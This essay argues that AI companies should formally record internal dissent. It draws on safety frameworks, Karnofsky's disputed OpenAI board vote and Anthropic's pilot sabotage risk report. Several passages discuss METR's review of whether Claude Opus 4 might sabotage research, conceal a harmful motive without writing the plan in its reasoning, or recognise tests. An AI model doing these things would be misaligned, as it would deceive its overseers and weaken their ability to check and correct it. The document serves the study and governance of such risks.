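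The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary. They can also raise concerns about breaches of the framework, which OpenAI promises to track and investigate. The company's leaders may decide without the group. A member's objection to the group's recommendation will reach later readers only if the person documenting the decision includes it.

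Under the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal governance bodies review the case for a model's safety. The framework explains when they should do so but has no procedure for recording an individual researcher's objection.

A channel for reporting breaches won't capture most disputes over a release. The tester who wanted another week thought Dan was about to make a mistake that broke no rules, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. If she has only a breach channel, she has to accuse a colleague of misconduct to record her objection, and a sensible person will often file nothing instead.

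Outside graders of AI companies have so far paid more attention to whistleblowing than to recorded dissent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies. The institute could easily also ask how many written objections each company received before its last major release, and how many got a written reply.

Anthropic also plans to keep and centralise logs of all its critical AI-development activities once its models can automate much of its research. The logs would be valuable to historians, but the company also intends to have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", both human and AI. An employee drafting an objection might wonder whether the AI will flag it, so Anthropic should state in advance that dissent doesn't count as concerning behaviour.

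### Anthropic's published reviews

In October 2025 Anthropic did more than its rules required by publishing a risk assessment together with two critical reviews. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might sabotage its work or otherwise act on harmful goals of their own, in ways that could later lead to catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4 and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Hubinger and his colleague Daniel Ziegler wrote the internal review, and METR wrote the external one.

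The internal team had the same information as the people who wrote the report. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman recalled that the team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. METR reached a similar verdict, and its review shows how precise a written disagreement can be.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists each objection separately and grades it as minor, significant or critical. For most objections, it identifies the disputed claim, often by quoting it, and explains what METR thinks is wrong. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a critical one probably would. The final version has nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones.

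Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was very unlikely to be hiding a harmful motive, because it would have had to plan its deception without ever writing the plan down in its reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. METR replied that hiding a motive might not need a plan. It could be intuitive to the model, or training could have instilled the habit, especially if the model had been penalised for revealing such reasoning. METR still thought this unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

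The review process also uncovered a factual error on that point. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and the authors revised parts of the report. If METR had accepted the first answer, it would have endorsed an unintentional mistake.

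METR was less successful in reaching staff. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their own answers agreed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose answers were broadly consistent with the company's but are very little evidence of what staff as a whole believe.

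METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. That answer is useful, but it covers only breaches of policy. It would not include the concerns of an employee who believed everyone had followed the policy but thought the risk assessment was too optimistic.

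Anthropic (2025) guarded against hindsight by setting an evidence cut-off of 20 August 2025, when it finished the main draft. Its later edits clarified the situation as it had been that summer. The cut-off was sensible because two newer models showed signs during the external review that they could tell when they were being tested. The report mentions those signs in a footnote and keeps them out of the main case.

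METR's own objections are harder to date. One of its significant issues is that Opus 4 might recognise a test more easily than Anthropic claimed. Readers can't tell whether METR raised this before or after the newer models showed the same tendency. An earlier version of its review had 17 minor and six significant issues, and METR published only the later version in October. Readers can see that the number fell, but not which objections Anthropic answered, which METR dropped, or which it added late.

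A company may improve a report because of criticism, and if only the final review survives, the critic will seem to have had little to complain about. In 2026 METR avoided this by publishing both its earlier and later reviews. In March METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March version, each with an appendix on the differences between them. In May it published an original and an updated review of a section on automated research, and advised readers to use the original because it addressed the text as METR had first received it.

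In the pilot, Bowman and colleagues did not answer METR's twelve issues one by one, so a reader can't tell which issues they rejected or why. Two sentences under each would have been enough to explain. They wrote that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews and that more time might have settled some disagreements. They published without waiting for consensus and listed possible improvements in an appendix.

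The external review's independence is fairly well documented. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential material but changed nothing. METR judged the company's own redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public report marked each one. For the later report on Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages withheld from the public and a draft of the internal team's review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

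These reviews are limited evidence about dissent for two reasons. Opus 4 was already on the market when the pilot began, and Anthropic described the report as practice that its policy did not yet rely on, so no release depended on the reviewers' conclusions. Both reviews also agreed with the company's conclusion. The harder test will come when a reviewer writes, a week before a launch, that the risk is too high. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR's questions about a risk report's methodology among the topics of late October, so public disagreement has at least continued.

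Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misaligned models. Claude can check an argument for gaps, but it wasn't in the meetings, and the assessment is about whether systems like it can be trusted. A short statement of how many employees disagreed with the assessment, and why, would take less work to produce and be harder to dismiss.

### Holden Karnofsky's vote

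Even a formal record can misstate a dissent if someone other than the dissenter writes it. In April 2026, Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker on a disputed vote by Holden Karnofsky, then a director of OpenAI. The board was considering converting the company from a nonprofit to a structure that could pay investors a limited profit, which OpenAI announced in 2019. Karnofsky thought the deal severely undervalued the nonprofit and said, "I can't do that in good faith."

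According to notes made at the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then said that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes record him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI told the reporters that several employees recall him abstaining, and provided the minutes.

The notes and the minutes are both stronger evidence than the employees' memories, which were about seven years old and may have been shaped by the minutes. Choosing between the two documents is harder. The published account does not identify who wrote the notes. Karnofsky is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law and later worked on Anthropic's pilot risk report, so he has ties to a rival, though he had no rival company to defend in 2019. If the notes quote the lawyer's remark accurately, it suggests why someone might have wanted a softer entry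 in the minutes.

Both documents could also be right. Karnofsky may have voted no, heard the lawyer and agreed to abstain so that the deal could go ahead quietly. Or he may have said no and learned of the abstention much later. Dated draft minutes, or an email from him that week, would probably show which happened. If the board approved the minutes at its next meeting, an investigator would want to know whether he attended and had read them.

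An abstention and a vote against also mean different things to a later reader. A director might abstain because of a conflict of interest or because they have no firm view, while a vote against shows regulators and historians that someone looked at the deal and thought it was wrong.

Requiring the person who objects to approve the sentence describing their objection would remove all this uncertainty. NASA already requires this for its joint document. Company law has a weaker version. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, which many US states have largely adopted, a director who attends a meeting generally counts as agreeing with its decisions unless the minutes show a dissent or abstention, or the director promptly gives written notice. OpenAI's nonprofit is registered in Delaware, which has its own code, but a director anywhere can send such a notice by email and should keep a copy.

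An objector should have the right to approve only the record of their own position. If Karnofsky could also rewrite the other directors' reasons, the minutes would become his account of the meeting. Where wording is disputed, the minutes can include both versions, as in a post-mortem.

### Lawsuits, silence and ritual

The most practical objection to dissent records, illustrated by the lawyer's remark about Karnofsky, is that an opponent may one day read them aloud in court. A memo warning of the exact harm that followed could cost a company a lot of money. This fear is reasonable, and careful wording can't remove it. Sending every objection through the legal department might keep some of them privileged, but it would also hide them from the investigators and future staff who need them.

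The company takes a risk either way, however. If the record shows that an executive ignored a serious warning without giving a reason, it will hurt the company in court, and it probably should. But if there is no proper record, executives will have only their memories, while critics will have private copies, as Sutskever did. A prompt, reasoned reply to an objection is often the best evidence that a decision was careful. It also helps if objectors stick to facts, predictions and requests. "The score fell by seven points and I want a week" is more useful than "we are being negligent", which is a legal conclusion that an engineer isn't qualified to draw.

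Even with a formal system, some people will voice objections without writing them down. A manager might say, "Let's not put this in the system yet," and mean it kindly. No rule can stop that, but a company can make filing an objection nearly as quick as talking about it. NASA lets people present an urgent disagreement orally as long as the documents follow. An AI company could adopt the same rule, with a five-line form due within one working day of the meeting. If the objector hasn't filed the form, the person who heard the objection should have to file it, and the objector should then check the wording. Clear limits on who may read the form would also help, as the dispute over the Kabul message showed. Whistleblower law offers little protection for an ordinary disagreement over a launch, so the company has to promise in its own rules that it won't punish people for filing.

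The third objection is that dissent becomes a formality. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House, described this in a 1968 essay in The Atlantic, *How Could Vietnam Happen?* Officials who doubted the war were allowed to voice their doubts as a matter of routine. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, regularly argued against escalation. He felt he had done his duty, his colleagues felt they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued. An AI company could easily do the same with a form, or with a review team whose criticism people expect but don't act on.

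Before a launch can go ahead, the decision-maker should have to answer the objector's specific request with a reason, not just "noted." The company should also check later whether the objectors' predictions came true. Suppose that over three years it overruled 20 written objections to launches, and three of those launches failed in the way the objector predicted. Of 100 launches without an objection, two failed. The launches that drew objections failed 15% of the time, against 2% for the rest, so an objection was a strong warning sign, even though the objectors were wrong 17 times out of 20 and could look like alarmists.

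That comparison leaves out the objections that worked. If a tester gets an extra week and fixes the fault, the launch succeeds and nobody can prove it would have failed. Companies should list accepted objections separately and record what changed as a result. They also need enough cases to learn from, and a small developer might wait years for 20. In the meantime, it can at least check whether each objector received a reply before the launch.
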